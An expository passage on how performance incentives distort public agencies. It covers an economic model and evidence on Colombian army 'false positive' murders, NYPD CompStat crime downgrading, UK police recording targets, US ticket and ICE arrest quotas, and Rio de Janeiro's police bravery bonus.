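Acemoglu and colleagues explain the murders with a version of the 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which an agent divides effort between several tasks. An officer chooses good effort a_T, which goes into fighting guerrillas, and bad effort a_F, which goes into murdering civilians. Two equations give the results:

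- True kills: q_T = a_T + ε_T
- Civilian deaths: q_F = χ(a_T + ε_T) + a_F + ε_F

Here ε_T and ε_F stand for luck. The number χ is the rate of collateral damage, at which civilians die by accident when soldiers fight real guerrillas. The army sees only the combined measure q_T + αq_F. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the chance of passing off a dead civilian as a guerrilla killed in combat. It is close to 0 where courts and investigators do their jobs and close to 1 where nobody checks.

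The officer receives a fixed amount plus b times the combined measure. The incentive strength b depends on the size of the rewards and how much the officer cares about them, so it is higher for someone who badly wants a promotion. The burden of effort on the officer is ½c_T·a_T² + ½c_F·a_F², so each additional unit of either kind is harder than the one before. In this simple version, effort of one kind does not make the other harder or easier.

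An extra unit of good effort raises the measure by 1 + αχ, with 1 for guerrillas killed and αχ for civilians killed by accident who pass as guerrillas. The officer therefore gains b(1 + αχ) from the extra unit and loses c_T·a_T to the effort. He adds effort until the two are equal, which gives a_T = b(1 + αχ)/c_T. An extra unit of bad effort raises the measure by only α, so by the same reasoning a_F = bα/c_F.

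The table works this out with both costs set to 1 and χ to 0.1.

| Situation | b | α | Good effort | Bad effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Better checks | 1 | 0.25 | 1.025 | 0.25 |
| Stronger rewards | 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 0.5 |

Halving α halves the effort that goes into murder and barely changes the effort that goes into fighting. Doubling the rewards doubles both. A government that doubles the rewards must therefore also halve α just to keep bad effort where it was. (The equations describe the logarithms of the numbers killed, so a bad effort of 0.5 does not mean half a murder.)

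Better checks can achieve more if the two kinds of effort compete, for example because soldiers who are out luring victims cannot patrol. Suppose we add the term 0.3·a_T·a_F to the cost of effort. At α = 0.5 and b = 1, the officer chooses a bad effort of about 0.2. If better checks lower α to 0.25, he chooses none, and raising b does not change this because fighting is now more worthwhile for him than murder at any level of reward. Good effort rises slightly, from 0.99 to 1.025.

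The model takes c_F, the cost of murder to the officer, as given. That cost can include conscience as well as danger, and is presumably enormous for most people. Borja's account suggests one way the rewards could have affected who commanded, as well as how commanders behaved. If officers who miss a kill quota lose their posts, those who refuse to murder will leave more often, and the army will be left with more officers for whom c_F is low.

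Acemoglu and colleagues also use the model to distinguish deliberate murder from accident. If every civilian death were accidental, weak courts would make fighting more profitable, because those deaths would also count toward rewards. Guerrilla and civilian deaths should then rise together. If officers were murdering civilians, weak courts should raise civilian deaths but might not raise guerrilla deaths at all.

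### Colonels, generals and courts

The study tests these predictions in 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Its data on killings come from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that combines press reports with accounts from clergy and other local sources. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer these data to official figures, with good reason. By the official count, the state killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas from 2002 to 2007, when estimates put the guerrillas' strength at about 15,000. Recruitment could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

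The study treats the rewards as in force from 2003 to 2008. The table gives averages per municipality and year, except in the last row.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians murdered as false positives | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Guerrilla attacks | 0.957 | 0.325 | 0.220 |
| Share of brigades under colonels | 11% | 22% | 44% |

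Murders of civilians rose about ninefold while the number of actual fighters killed fell by almost a third. If the civilians had been collateral damage, we would expect the two numbers to rise and fall together. But the totals do not isolate the effect of the rewards from that of other changes, such as the collapse of peace talks in 2002 and the guerrillas' later withdrawal to more remote areas.

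The study therefore compares places where the rewards should have had different effects. The army's rapid growth had left it short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of brigades that only generals had commanded before. Promotion to general is the hardest for a Colombian officer to get. Colonels commanded almost ten times as many battalions as there were regular brigades, and a colonel who led a brigade could hope that its results would earn him the promotion. In the model, colonels have a higher b than generals under the same rules.

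Acemoglu and colleagues measure the weakness of local courts by the share of all complaints against public servants from 1995 to 1999 that concerned judicial officials. A share has an advantage over a count because people in some municipalities complain less about everyone. It is still an imperfect measure of α, because a court that annoys powerful people by doing its job might also attract complaints.

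The study compares how much murders changed after 2002 in municipalities with weak courts and in those with strong courts. The difference between the two changes is the estimate. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the places and of anything that changed equally across the country. It also allows for separate trends in places that differed in population, poverty, coca growing, earlier attacks and many other respects.

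Murders rose significantly more where courts were weak and where colonels commanded. The estimate for courts is about four times its standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, while the estimate for colonels is about twice its standard error, close to the minimum that researchers normally require. Neither difference was visible in 2002, before the rewards, or in 2009. Kills of real fighters did not rise more where courts were weak, which suggests that the additional civilian deaths there were murders rather than accidents.

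The study then estimates how many of the 1,181 murders in its data would have been prevented by better checks or different commanders. If every municipality had matched those with the lowest share of judicial complaints, there would have been about 112 fewer murders, or just under 10 percent, and slightly more guerrillas and paramilitaries would have died. If generals had commanded every brigade, there would have been about 72 fewer murders, or 6 percent, and about 2 percent fewer kills of real fighters. Reducing the murders in these ways would thus have barely weakened the army's fight against the guerrillas.

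These effects are much smaller than the ninefold rise, and together they account for less than a sixth of the murders. The effect of colonels is small partly because they commanded fewer than a quarter of the brigades on average. But most of the murders happened for reasons unrelated to the commander's rank or the quality of the local courts. Acemoglu and colleagues think the rewards may have mattered far more, but their comparison cannot measure that because the rewards took effect everywhere at once.

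Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal effects, and that other factors that changed over time could explain the patterns. The result for courts is firmer than the one for colonels, because it barely changes when the model includes a separate trend for each municipality. The estimate for colonels shrinks by a third to a half with those trends, and it is usually not statistically significant without the controls for local conditions. Fewer than 1 percent of brigades had colonels in 2003 and 2004, so nearly all of the evidence about them comes from later years.

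Colonels might also have had less experience or less control over their troops than generals. The best evidence against this is that the difference disappeared in 2009, even though by then colonels commanded more brigades than ever. Comparing the same officers before and after promotion would be a better test, but only 13 of the 158 officers in the data led a brigade at both ranks.

The sharp drop after 2008 also has more than one possible cause. The army murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá, and the press coverage that followed led the government to change the rewards, dismiss officers and strengthen investigations. In the model, b and α fell at about the same time, so the drop does not show which mattered more.

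Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies from developing countries in which stronger incentives for public servants generally worked. Somebody usually monitored the work in those cases. A scheme for nurses in India, where monitoring largely broke down, failed. The Colombian army combined strong rewards with unusually poor checks, because the same unit identified the guerrilla, killed him and reported the result.

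### Security and the courts

Guerrilla attacks fell by about two-thirds between the first period and the second, but the rewards may not have been the reason. By then the army was much larger and the guerrillas had moved into more remote areas. If the rewards had improved security, attacks should have fallen most where commanders had the strongest incentive to earn them. Acemoglu and colleagues find no such pattern for attacks by guerrillas or by paramilitaries, the right-wing armed groups that also fought in the war.

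Government attacks on armed groups became less common under colonels. In a given year, a municipality where colonels led all the brigades was about 4 percentage points less likely to see such an attack than one where generals did. This is evidence against the idea that the rewards made ambitious officers fight harder. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the murders destroyed trust in the army and the state, which could have offset any military gains, but they call this explanation speculative.

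The rewards may also have weakened the institutions meant to limit the damage. In the model, an officer who can pass off murders as combat kills gains whenever α rises. If we use the numbers from the first table and ignore his dislike of risk, a rise in α from 0.25 to 0.5 is worth 0.12 to him when b is 1 and 0.48 when b is 2. Doubling the rewards therefore quadruples what he would gain by bribing an investigator or frightening a witness.

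The data support this prediction, but not strongly. During the reward period, the share of complaints that concerned judicial officials rose by 1.5 percentage points more where colonels commanded all the brigades than where generals did, compared with an average share of only 7 percent. Municipalities with colonels were already on a different trend in 2002, which weakens the result, although this earlier difference disappears when the study excludes outliers. Acemoglu and colleagues also collected cases of officers corrupting and obstructing the judiciary.

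If officers can weaken the courts, rewards can affect the quality of verification. A government might introduce strong rewards after judging its courts adequate, and the rewards could then make the courts worse. Guatemala's truth commission described a similar decline during that country's civil war, when the judiciary submitted to the security forces' demands.

### What the peace tribunal has established

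On 19 November 2026 the JEP published its findings on the national pattern. It concluded that a de facto policy made the number of combat deaths the main indicator of operational success between 2005 and 2008. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) summarises the evidence, which includes the army's operational and intelligence records and 827 voluntary statements.

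Several figures for the number of victims are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Victims | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 7,961 | 1990–2016 | People whom the JEP can name, from merged databases, reports and testimony |
| 6,402 | 2002–2008 | An older, approximate JEP figure |
| 2,702 | 2002–2008 | Deaths for which the JEP has established the time, place and manner |
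| 2,077 | 2005–2008 | The part of the 2,702 that falls in these four years |

The largest figure is still growing. El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) reports that the tribunal had just added 124 names. Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) cites both 6,402 and 2,702. The smaller number is consistent with the larger one, since naming a victim takes less evidence than establishing how that person died. Radio Santa Fe's headline gives 2,702 for 2005–2008, but its article correctly gives 2,077.

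The study by Acemoglu and colleagues includes 1,181 murders, fewer than half of the 2,702. It therefore misses many cases, even allowing for the municipalities it leaves out. If local reporters and priests missed more murders where courts were weak and witnesses were afraid, the study understates how much courts mattered.

The JEP's figures imply 625 deaths from 2002 to 2004 (2,702 minus 2,077), or about 208 a year. From 2005 to 2008 the average was about 519 a year, with a peak of 856 in 2007. The rewards in Directive 29 date only from November 2005, so they cannot have started the murders, though they may have helped to increase them.

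The murders also had causes other than the rewards. The JEP traces the earlier ones to soldiers' view of some civilians as guerrilla sympathisers, collusion with paramilitaries, and pressure for results. Over time these gave way to a common purpose of making units look successful. Europa Press' *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) describes both kinds of murder around Dabeiba, in the north-west, between 1997 and 2007. Soldiers killed local farmers whom they falsely accused of guerrilla ties, and they also lured in outsiders to kill and present as results. The first kind of murder could have happened without any reward for kills, but the second makes little sense without one.

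Penalties at the JEP depend on whether and when the accused admit their part. Those who admit it promptly and help the victims receive restorative sanctions, which restrict their liberty and require work such as clearing mines or rebuilding roads, but involve no prison. Those who admit it late face five to eight years of detention, and those who deny it and lose at trial face up to 20 years in prison. Rewarding confession could tempt an accused officer to say what the judges want to hear, but some confessions have produced evidence that others can check. Statements by five former commanders in the Dabeiba case led to the recovery of 77 bodies.

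Those five received restorative sanctions of five to six years on 13 November 2026 for crimes against 35 victims. In July, the JEP's appeals section had upheld similar sanctions on 12 former members of the La Popa battalion in Valledupar. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP confirma sanciones propias impuestas a 12 exintegrantes del Batallón ‘La Popa’* (2026) reports 135 victims in 77 incidents between 2002 and 2005. El País's *JEP extingue la acción penal a 35 militares vinculados a falsos positivos* (2026) reports that in June the JEP ended criminal proceedings against 35 soldiers from another battalion who had told what they knew and taken part in restorative work with victims.

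León Durán at first denied responsibility and changed his position only in 2025. He received five years, nine months and one day, according to Publimetro Colombia's *JEP condenó a teniente coronel (r) a 5 años de cárcel* (2026). In October a former commander of La Popa, the retired colonel Juan Carlos Figueroa Suárez, received six years and three months for 38 murders. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026) reports that the court also ordered the state to revoke the decorations he had earned for operational results. Figueroa told the victims that he had to answer for what he had ordered and for what he should have checked and prevented.

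In its November findings, the JEP extended responsibility to the people who set the measure. It named ten retired generals who had served in division commands, a joint command, the army's inspectorate and its top command, and called on seven of them to acknowledge responsibility. The inspectorate matters here because an internal check offers little protection if the people who run it belong to the hierarchy that benefits from high kill counts.

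The other three, Mario Montoya, Óscar González Peña and Luis Roberto Pico Hernández, have repeatedly said they will not. Montoya commanded the army from February 2006 to November 2008. The JEP holds that he institutionalised the policy of counting bodies and introduced measures that only appeared to respond to reports of irregularities. No court has convicted the three men of these charges. Their cases have gone to the JEP's prosecutors for adversarial proceedings, in which they can contest the evidence.

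## What do arrest quotas and crime-figure targets do to police work?

Police officers decide which complaints to record as crimes as well as whom to stop and arrest, so they can change some of their figures through paperwork alone, whereas the Colombian soldiers needed a body for every combat kill they reported. Quotas that reward high numbers of stops, tickets or arrests give officers a reason to act against people they would otherwise leave alone, while targets that reward low crime figures give them a reason to record fewer crimes or less serious ones. Crime targets are also easier to cheat on, because a victim whose robbery is recorded as lost property may never find out, while someone whom the police wrongly arrest can complain or sue.

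### CompStat and New York's crime figures

In 1994 the New York Police Department (NYPD), under commissioner William Bratton, began holding weekly meetings called CompStat. Senior chiefs questioned precinct commanders about the latest crime figures and maps for their areas. Commanders had to explain any increase and say what they were doing about it, and those who repeatedly had no good answer could lose their commands. The most important figures covered seven serious "index" crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft.

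The meetings helped chiefs send officers where crime was rising. But the commanders whose careers depended on the figures also supervised the officers who wrote the crime reports. A theft had to exceed $1,000 to count as grand larceny, an index crime. Retired commanders described colleagues who looked up lower prices for stolen goods to bring thefts below that threshold, according to The New York Times. Others said that commanders or their aides went to crime scenes to persuade victims to drop complaints or change their accounts.

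A small number of such changes can reverse a trend. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 index crimes one year and 1,020 the next. If it downgrades 40 of the 1,020, it reports a 2 percent fall instead of a 2 percent rise.

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his supervisors in 2008 and 2009. On the tapes, which the *Village Voice* published in 2010, supervisors demanded more tickets and stops but discouraged the same officers from reporting serious crime. For example, they told officers not to take a robbery report if the victim would not come to the station. After Schoolcraft took his evidence to the department's investigators, police officials had him committed to a psychiatric hospital (HuffPost, 2012). An internal police investigation later confirmed much of what he had said about crime reports.

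John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman tried to find out how common it was for police to change crime reports improperly. For *NYPD's Compstat* (2010), they sent an anonymous questionnaire to about 1,200 retired officers who had reached the rank of captain or higher, and 491 replied. They asked whether CompStat had increased pressure to lower crime figures and whether that pressure had made the figures less accurate. Eterno told ABC7 New York that more than 80 respondents reported unethical changes to crime reports. That is about a sixth of those who replied, but some had retired before CompStat began, so the share was probably higher among those who had worked under it.

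A larger survey in 2012 covered retired officers of all ranks. A review of the two researchers' book, *The Crime Numbers Game*, reports that 1,962 people responded, of whom 871 had served in the CompStat era. About half of the 871 said they had personal knowledge of manipulation, and more than 80 percent of that half said they knew of three or more instances. That is roughly 350 officers, or two in five of the CompStat-era respondents.

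These surveys cannot show how many reports were false, since several officers may remember the same case. Officers with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. The NYPD's spokesman, Paul Browne, complained that the 2012 report did not explain how the researchers had built their sample, although HuffPost noted that he did not dispute the findings. The researchers were not neutral by then either, and they later wrote an expert report for Schoolcraft's lawsuit against the city. Still, the retired commanders were criticising a system they had helped to run, as were the generals who answered Kinnard's questionnaire about Vietnam.

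Raymond Kelly, then police commissioner, had dismissed the first survey as old news, but in early 2011 he appointed three former federal prosecutors, the Crime Reporting Review Committee, to examine how the department audited its crime figures. The committee published its report in July 2013. It called the audits "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo (2013), but also found that misclassified reports might have had an appreciable effect on some crime rates. The audits were designed mainly to catch honest mistakes. An officer who wanted to manipulate a report faced few other controls, according to a passage quoted in *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013).

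Kelly accepted the committee's recommendations. Morganteen (2013) reported that these included regular outside review of the audits and more accountability for officers and supervisors responsible for "egregious" errors.

### How much of the fall in crime was real?

Eterno and Silverman's critics in City Journal, a magazine that has defended CompStat, argue that New York's fall in crime was real. The evidence supports them on the long-term trend. The city had more than 2,200 murders in 1990 and fewer than 500 in 2009. Murder is the hardest index crime to hide, because the city's health department keeps its own records of deaths. The criminologist Franklin Zimring found that these records closely matched the police figures. He also found a similarly steep decline in insurers' records of stolen cars, which don't depend on what the police write down because owners report thefts to their insurers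 to get compensation.

Victim surveys provide another check because they cover crimes whether or not the police recorded them. Patrick Langan and Matthew Durose of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared New Yorkers' answers in the national victim survey with police figures for the 1990s and found that violent crime had dropped sharply in both.

The evidence on assault is less clear. Eterno and Silverman pointed to hospital data in which emergency visits for assault rose in the early 2000s while the police figures fell. Changes in how hospitals classified injuries could explain some of that difference. But police also have more discretion in classifying assaults than murders, because an officer has to decide whether an injury is serious enough for a felony.

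Crime in New York most likely fell a great deal over two decades, while manipulation exaggerated some of the smaller annual declines. A commander who had already halved burglaries still had to improve on the previous year's figure. Commanders may therefore have been more tempted to downgrade reports as real reductions became harder.

### Recording and detection targets in England and Wales

Police forces in England and Wales had targets for lowering recorded crime and for detections, which are crimes for which the police have identified an offender and, usually, taken formal action such as a charge, a caution or a fixed fine. In the 2000s the government set a national target for "offences brought to justice", which rose to 1.25 million a year. A caution for a playground fight counted as much towards that target as a conviction for rape, and took far less work.

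Forces could raise their detection rate, the number of detections divided by the number of recorded crimes, without solving more of the crimes victims reported. Suppose a unit has 100 recorded crimes and 20 detections, a rate of 20 percent. If its officers catch ten people with cannabis, they add ten crimes and ten detections, and the rate rises to 27 percent. If they instead cancel 20 unsolved crimes on the grounds that no crime took place, the rate rises to 25 percent.

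In 2013 the police complaints commission found that a sexual offences unit in Southwark, London, had encouraged officers in 2008 and 2009 to take retraction statements from women whose rape allegations seemed unlikely to lead to a prosecution. The police could then classify the allegations as "no crime", which improved the unit's detection rate. One of the accused men later killed his two children.

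In November 2013 James Patrick, a London police constable who had analysed his force's crime data, told a House of Commons committee that officers were downgrading crimes and wrongly cancelling rape reports. National statisticians had separate grounds to doubt the police figures, because in the five years to 2011–12 police-recorded crime had fallen about twice as fast as comparable crimes in the national victim survey.

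In January 2014, before the committee had finished its inquiry, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics designation from police-recorded crime but kept it for the victim survey. The designation certifies that official figures meet a code of practice on quality and trustworthiness. The authority had not established how large the error was, but it no longer had enough confidence in the underlying police records.

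In April 2014, a UK parliamentary committee reported strong evidence that police under-recorded crime, particularly rape and other sexual offences (UK Parliament, *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics*, 2014). The committee blamed lax compliance with the national recording standard and concluded that numerical targets gave officers a reason to misrecord crimes. Its chair, Bernard Jenkin, also blamed poor leadership. Later that year, the police inspectorate estimated that forces failed to record about one in five of the crimes people reported to them (HMIC, 2014).

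Targets cannot explain all of those missing crimes. The government had abolished its national policing targets by 2010, although many forces kept their own. Heavy workloads and poor training also lead officers to leave crimes unrecorded. Even in a force with no targets, an officer can avoid a long investigation by not recording a rape allegation.

### Quotas for tickets and arrests

Another New York officer, Adhyl Polanco, made his own recordings in the Bronx in 2008. GBH (2015) describes one in which a man Polanco identified as a sergeant warned that the monthly requirement could rise to "25 and one" or "35 and one", meaning 25 or 35 tickets and one arrest. Bratton, who had returned as commissioner in 2014, said that the department had no quotas and that he cared more about the quality of arrests than the quantity. The department did have "performance goals", but Judge Shira Scheindlin wrote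 in 2013 that it was difficult to see any difference between these and quotas.

Supervisors have a reason to use such numbers because, like most principals, they cannot watch their agents at work. A deputy chief who admitted setting a quota in a Brooklyn precinct said his officers had not been doing their job without one. Police chiefs in central Ohio objected to a proposed ban on quotas, arguing that a supervisor who spoke to an officer with no arrests all year could appear to be imposing a quota.

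Using records of the NYPD's street stops from 2003 to 2016, Cauley (2018) found in *The Early Bird Gets the Worm* that there was less enforcement in the last two weeks of the month than in the first two. Many drivers expect the opposite, a rush of tickets at the end of the month as officers hurry to meet their quotas.

| Result of the stop | Change in the last two weeks of the month |
|---|---|
| Arrest | −10.1% |
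| Summons | −6.9% |
| Neither | −3.3% |

Cauley argues that officers work ahead of the required pace early in the month because they cannot be sure how many offences they will come across, and their superiors punish them for falling short. Once they are fairly sure of meeting the quota, they slow down and begin to avoid difficult encounters. Cauley uses the size of the person stopped as a rough measure of difficulty and finds that officers become less likely to stop large people as the month goes on.

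Cauley finds that the monthly pattern remains after he accounts for the timing of welfare payments. Those payments might make crime itself follow a monthly cycle, for instance because they arrive early in the month and some recipients spend them on drugs. But all the officers in his data worked for the same department, so he has no comparison group without monthly goals. A study of state highway patrols includes such a comparison. Its co-author Griffin Edwards told The McDowell News for *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas* that tickets peaked near the middle of the month under a quota and stayed fairly even without one. The busiest days differ between the two studies, but neither shows a rush at the deadline.

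A quota may also lower the quality of police work. Edwards and Rushin (2024) examined traffic and pedestrian stops by eleven law enforcement agencies in states that had changed their quota laws. After states restricted quotas, coercive policing did not decline and may even have increased slightly, but the quality of traffic stops and vehicle searches may have improved. A quota counts a pointless stop the same as a useful one, so we would expect officers to be more selective without one. The evidence is tentative, though, partly because departments can replace a banned quota with informal pressure.

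Scheindlin's 2013 ruling on the constitutionality of the NYPD's stops suggests how low the quality of stops could fall. Officers made about 4.4 million stops between 2004 and mid-2012, and about 88 percent ended without an arrest or a summons. Officers frisked about half of the people they stopped and found a weapon in 1.5 percent of the frisks. Many of the stops were therefore false alarms, although some of the people released may have been involved in crimes that the officers could not prove.

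Pressure for arrests can also produce charges without adequate evidence. In December 2024, Phoenix police arrested Brianna Longoria for driving under the influence of drugs, although she had passed a breathalyser test. The McDowell News describes body camera footage from the station in which one officer worries about losing her place on the squad if she makes no such arrest. She says she can't just "conjure one up", and the officer who stopped Longoria replies, "You can." Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Longoria is suing. The Phoenix police say they have no quotas for these arrests.

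### 3,000 immigration arrests a day

The largest current dispute about an arrest quota concerns US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants inside the country. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, demanded that agents seek to arrest 3,000 people a day. That was about three times the rate early in President Donald Trump's second term. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration orders ICE to more than triple number of daily arrests* (2025) reported that Miller then said on Fox News that the administration was "looking to set" a goal of at least 3,000.

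But two months later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told a federal appeals court in a letter that nobody had directed ICE's leadership or field offices to meet any numerical quota or target. The department conceded that the quotation from a White House adviser might be accurate, but denied that the goal had become policy. Tom Homan, Trump's "border czar", had also denied that there was a quota while telling reporters that 3,000 arrests a day was not enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* (2025).

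An ICE officer later testified in another case that his team was verbally ordered "to target eight arrests per day", according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*. His testimony and the government's letter could both be accurate if no written policy existed, but officers given such an order still have a target to meet.

The agency has never sustained a rate close to 3,000 a day. The table combines an average from Axios' *New data* (2025) with later figures from Kocher's *ICE’s Summer Enforcement Surge Driven by People with No Criminal History* (2026). Both draw on records that the Deportation Data Project, a university research group, obtained through a lawsuit.

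| Period | Average arrests a day |
|---|---|
| 20 January to 15 October 2025 | 821 |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | about 1,190 |
| June 2026 | 1,421 |
| July 2026 | 1,585 |

Federal officers killed two US citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026, and after the public outcry arrests dropped below 30,000 in February. Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem in March and promised quieter enforcement. But in late June ICE officials heard that 2,000 arrests a day was the new standard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Immigrant arrests surge to 10,000 in 5 days as ICE clamps down* (2026). Their superiors told them to put 80 percent of their officers on arrest operations and to have as many as possible working seven days a week.

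As ICE made more arrests, a larger share were of people without a conviction. *Immigration Enforcement in the First Nine Months of the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) compares the month before Trump's inauguration with the month to mid-October 2025. Arrests of people with convictions for violent crimes rose by about 30 percent, arrests of people with other convictions doubled, and arrests of people without any conviction rose sevenfold. According to the Brennan Center, the share of new detainees with a conviction fell from 63 percent in the two weeks before the inauguration to 31 percent in early October.

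By these figures, most of the additional arrests were of people without convictions. If ICE had made 100 arrests before the inauguration, about 37 would have been of such people. Blair and Hausman found that total arrests roughly quadrupled, so ICE would then have made about 400, of which 69 percent, or 276, were of people without convictions. They would therefore account for about 239 of the 300 additional arrests, or four in five.

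Some of the people arrested without convictions were facing criminal charges. Kocher counts only people with neither a conviction nor a pending charge, and finds that they made up about 47 percent of arrests in June 2026 and more than half in July. During the summer surge, arrests of this group more than doubled, while arrests of people with convictions or charges rose by just under 20 percent.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that nobody had reviewed or audited the released data, and that nearly 70 percent of the people ICE had arrested had convictions or pending charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ICE is arresting soaring numbers of immigrants with no criminal record* (2026) puts the share since Trump returned to office at just over 60 percent. An average over that whole period can hide the recent change because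 it includes earlier months, when more of the people arrested had records. The spokesperson also said that all of those arrested had committed a crime by entering the country illegally. But many entered legally and overstayed a visa, which is generally a civil violation.

A numerical goal would explain the change well. There are only so many people with serious convictions, and they are often hard to find, while someone who shows up for a scheduled immigration appointment is easy to arrest. Officers have made arrests at check-ins, courthouses and airports. Julia Gelatt of the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, says that pressure for more arrests leads ICE to arrest whoever is "easiest to locate on any given day".

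But the administration also changed the rules on whom ICE should arrest. Under President Joe Biden, ICE had often declined to take people from local jails who did not meet its enforcement priorities, and the new administration largely dropped those priorities. It also ended temporary protection from deportation for hundreds of thousands of people. Congress provided billions of dollars for more officers and detention space. These changes would have raised the share of arrested people without convictions even if Miller had never mentioned a number, and the data do not show how much of the increase was due to the goal.

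Whether the change is a distortion depends on what the government wanted. Total arrests became a poor measure of success if the goal was to remove "the worst of the worst", as officials have often said, but a better one if it was to deport as many people as possible. Art Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours stricter controls, argues that immigrants without criminal records will not leave voluntarily unless they face a real threat of arrest.

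These two goals came into conflict in September 2026. ICE officers received verbal orders to stop arresting people without criminal records, but the administration soon called the guidance a mistake and reversed it, according to Raw Story's *ICE agents 'shocked and frustrated' after being told to 'scale back'* (2026). At July's rate, the order would have cut arrests to fewer than 800 a day. In early October, ICE's leaders told agents to return to the goal of 3,000 a day, or 19,000 a week to allow for quieter weekends. DHS again said there were "NO quotas on arrests", as Hartley (2026) reports in *Secret Order to ICE Agents Revealed as Republicans Panic*.

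After Republican losses in the November midterm elections, Trump conceded that enforcement had been "too tough" in some cases, and mentioned immigrants who had jobs and paid taxes. Less than a week later, DHS announced a record of more than 491,000 arrests for the fiscal year that ended in September (Rahman, 2026, *ICE Touts Record Arrest Numbers Days After Trump Called Policy ‘Too Tough’*). That is about 1,345 a day, less than half of Miller's goal. Trump has since made Miller the White House chief of staff, and officials told CBS News that they do not expect the crackdown to ease (*ICE unlikely to scale back crackdown, sources say, citing Stephen Miller's promotion*, 2026).

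## What happens when police are rewarded for killings?

In the 1990s, the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro raised police officers' pay for acts of bravery, often in shootouts that left suspects dead. From 2009 it rewarded them when violent deaths fell, and it soon counted killings by the police among those deaths. We can therefore compare the same police under opposite rewards, although much else in Rio changed between the two periods.

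### The Wild West bonus

Marcello Alencar, who favoured a harder line on crime, became governor in 1995 and put a retired army general in charge of public security. That November he issued a decree that let him raise an individual's pay by 50 to 150 percent for "special merit". The decree covered the military police, who patrol the streets, the civil police, who investigate crimes, and firefighters. Romão (2021), in *Controle de resultados da Administração aplicado à segurança pública*, explains that the raise became part of the recipient's regular salary, so one award could leave base pay more than doubled long after the event. Brazilians called it the *gratificação faroeste*, or Wild West bonus. According to RioOnWatch's *Rio de Janeiro State Legislature Revives ‘Wild West Bonus’*, its supporters believed that officers who earned money in confrontations would refuse money from gangs.

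Alencar gave awards to thousands of people in more than eighty decrees, which listed the reasons. Many recipients had exchanged fire with suspects and put them "out of combat". Others had made arrests or solved murders. A few received awards for acts unrelated to crime, including a mechanic who looked after a fire station's vehicles, people who rescued captive reptiles, and people who spent almost five hours persuading an American not to jump off Sugarloaf Mountain.

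Officers could therefore earn the bonus without killing anyone. But Alencar had set no fixed criteria, so they had to guess from earlier awards what would qualify. A shootout that ended with dead traffickers and seized rifles was easy to describe as brave. Some investigators did receive the bonus, but officers complained at the time that it discouraged slower and safer investigative work, according to RioOnWatch.

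The sociologist Ignacio Cano examined killings by Rio's police from 1993 to 1996 and found an average of 4.2 bullet entry wounds per body. Sixty-five percent of the dead had at least one shot from behind, 61 percent had at least one in the head, and 40 cases involved shots at point-blank range. These wounds suggest that many of the deaths were executions. Because nearly three of the four years came before the decree, the findings do not show that the bonus caused the executions.

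Cano also compared the number of people the police killed with the number they wounded. If officers shoot only to stop an attacker, we would expect many of the people they hit to survive. MercoPress (2009) reported that the police killed 1.7 people for each one they wounded in 1995, and 3.5 by 2009. Cano blamed the bonus for making armed conflict a security policy. But the second figure dates from about a decade after the bonus ended, so either the bonus's effects outlasted the payments or something else also contributed.

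Officers recorded such deaths as "resistance", meaning the suspect had attacked them. Some years later the state's attorney general, Marfan Martins Vieira, told Human Rights Watch that he believed a large percentage of the reported shootouts were "simulated". He admitted that his office had prosecuted very few of them and blamed poor investigations by the civil police.

The state legislature repealed the bonus in 1998, and a new governor formally revoked the decree again in 2000. The raises had strained the budget and left some officers earning more than their superiors. They were hard to cancel because the state's courts ruled that the government could not end existing awards with a general order. In 1999 the state introduced a smaller monthly bonus, of up to 500 reais, for police in areas where crime fell or police work improved. Officers under investigation for misconduct could collect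 it only once cleared. The scheme soon faded for lack of money and police interest.

### Paying for fewer deaths

The next attempt, a target system that Governor Sérgio Cabral introduced in June 2009, lasted longer. It divided the state into about forty areas and set each a ceiling every six months for violent deaths, vehicle robberies and street robberies. Violent deaths carried the most weight in ranking the areas. Everyone in an area that met its targets could earn a bonus, whatever their police rank. *Police performance and violent crime in Rio de Janeiro* (Misse, 2021) reports that by 2013 officers in the best area received 13,500 reais each, several months' pay for many of them, and those in areas that only met the target received at least 4,500.

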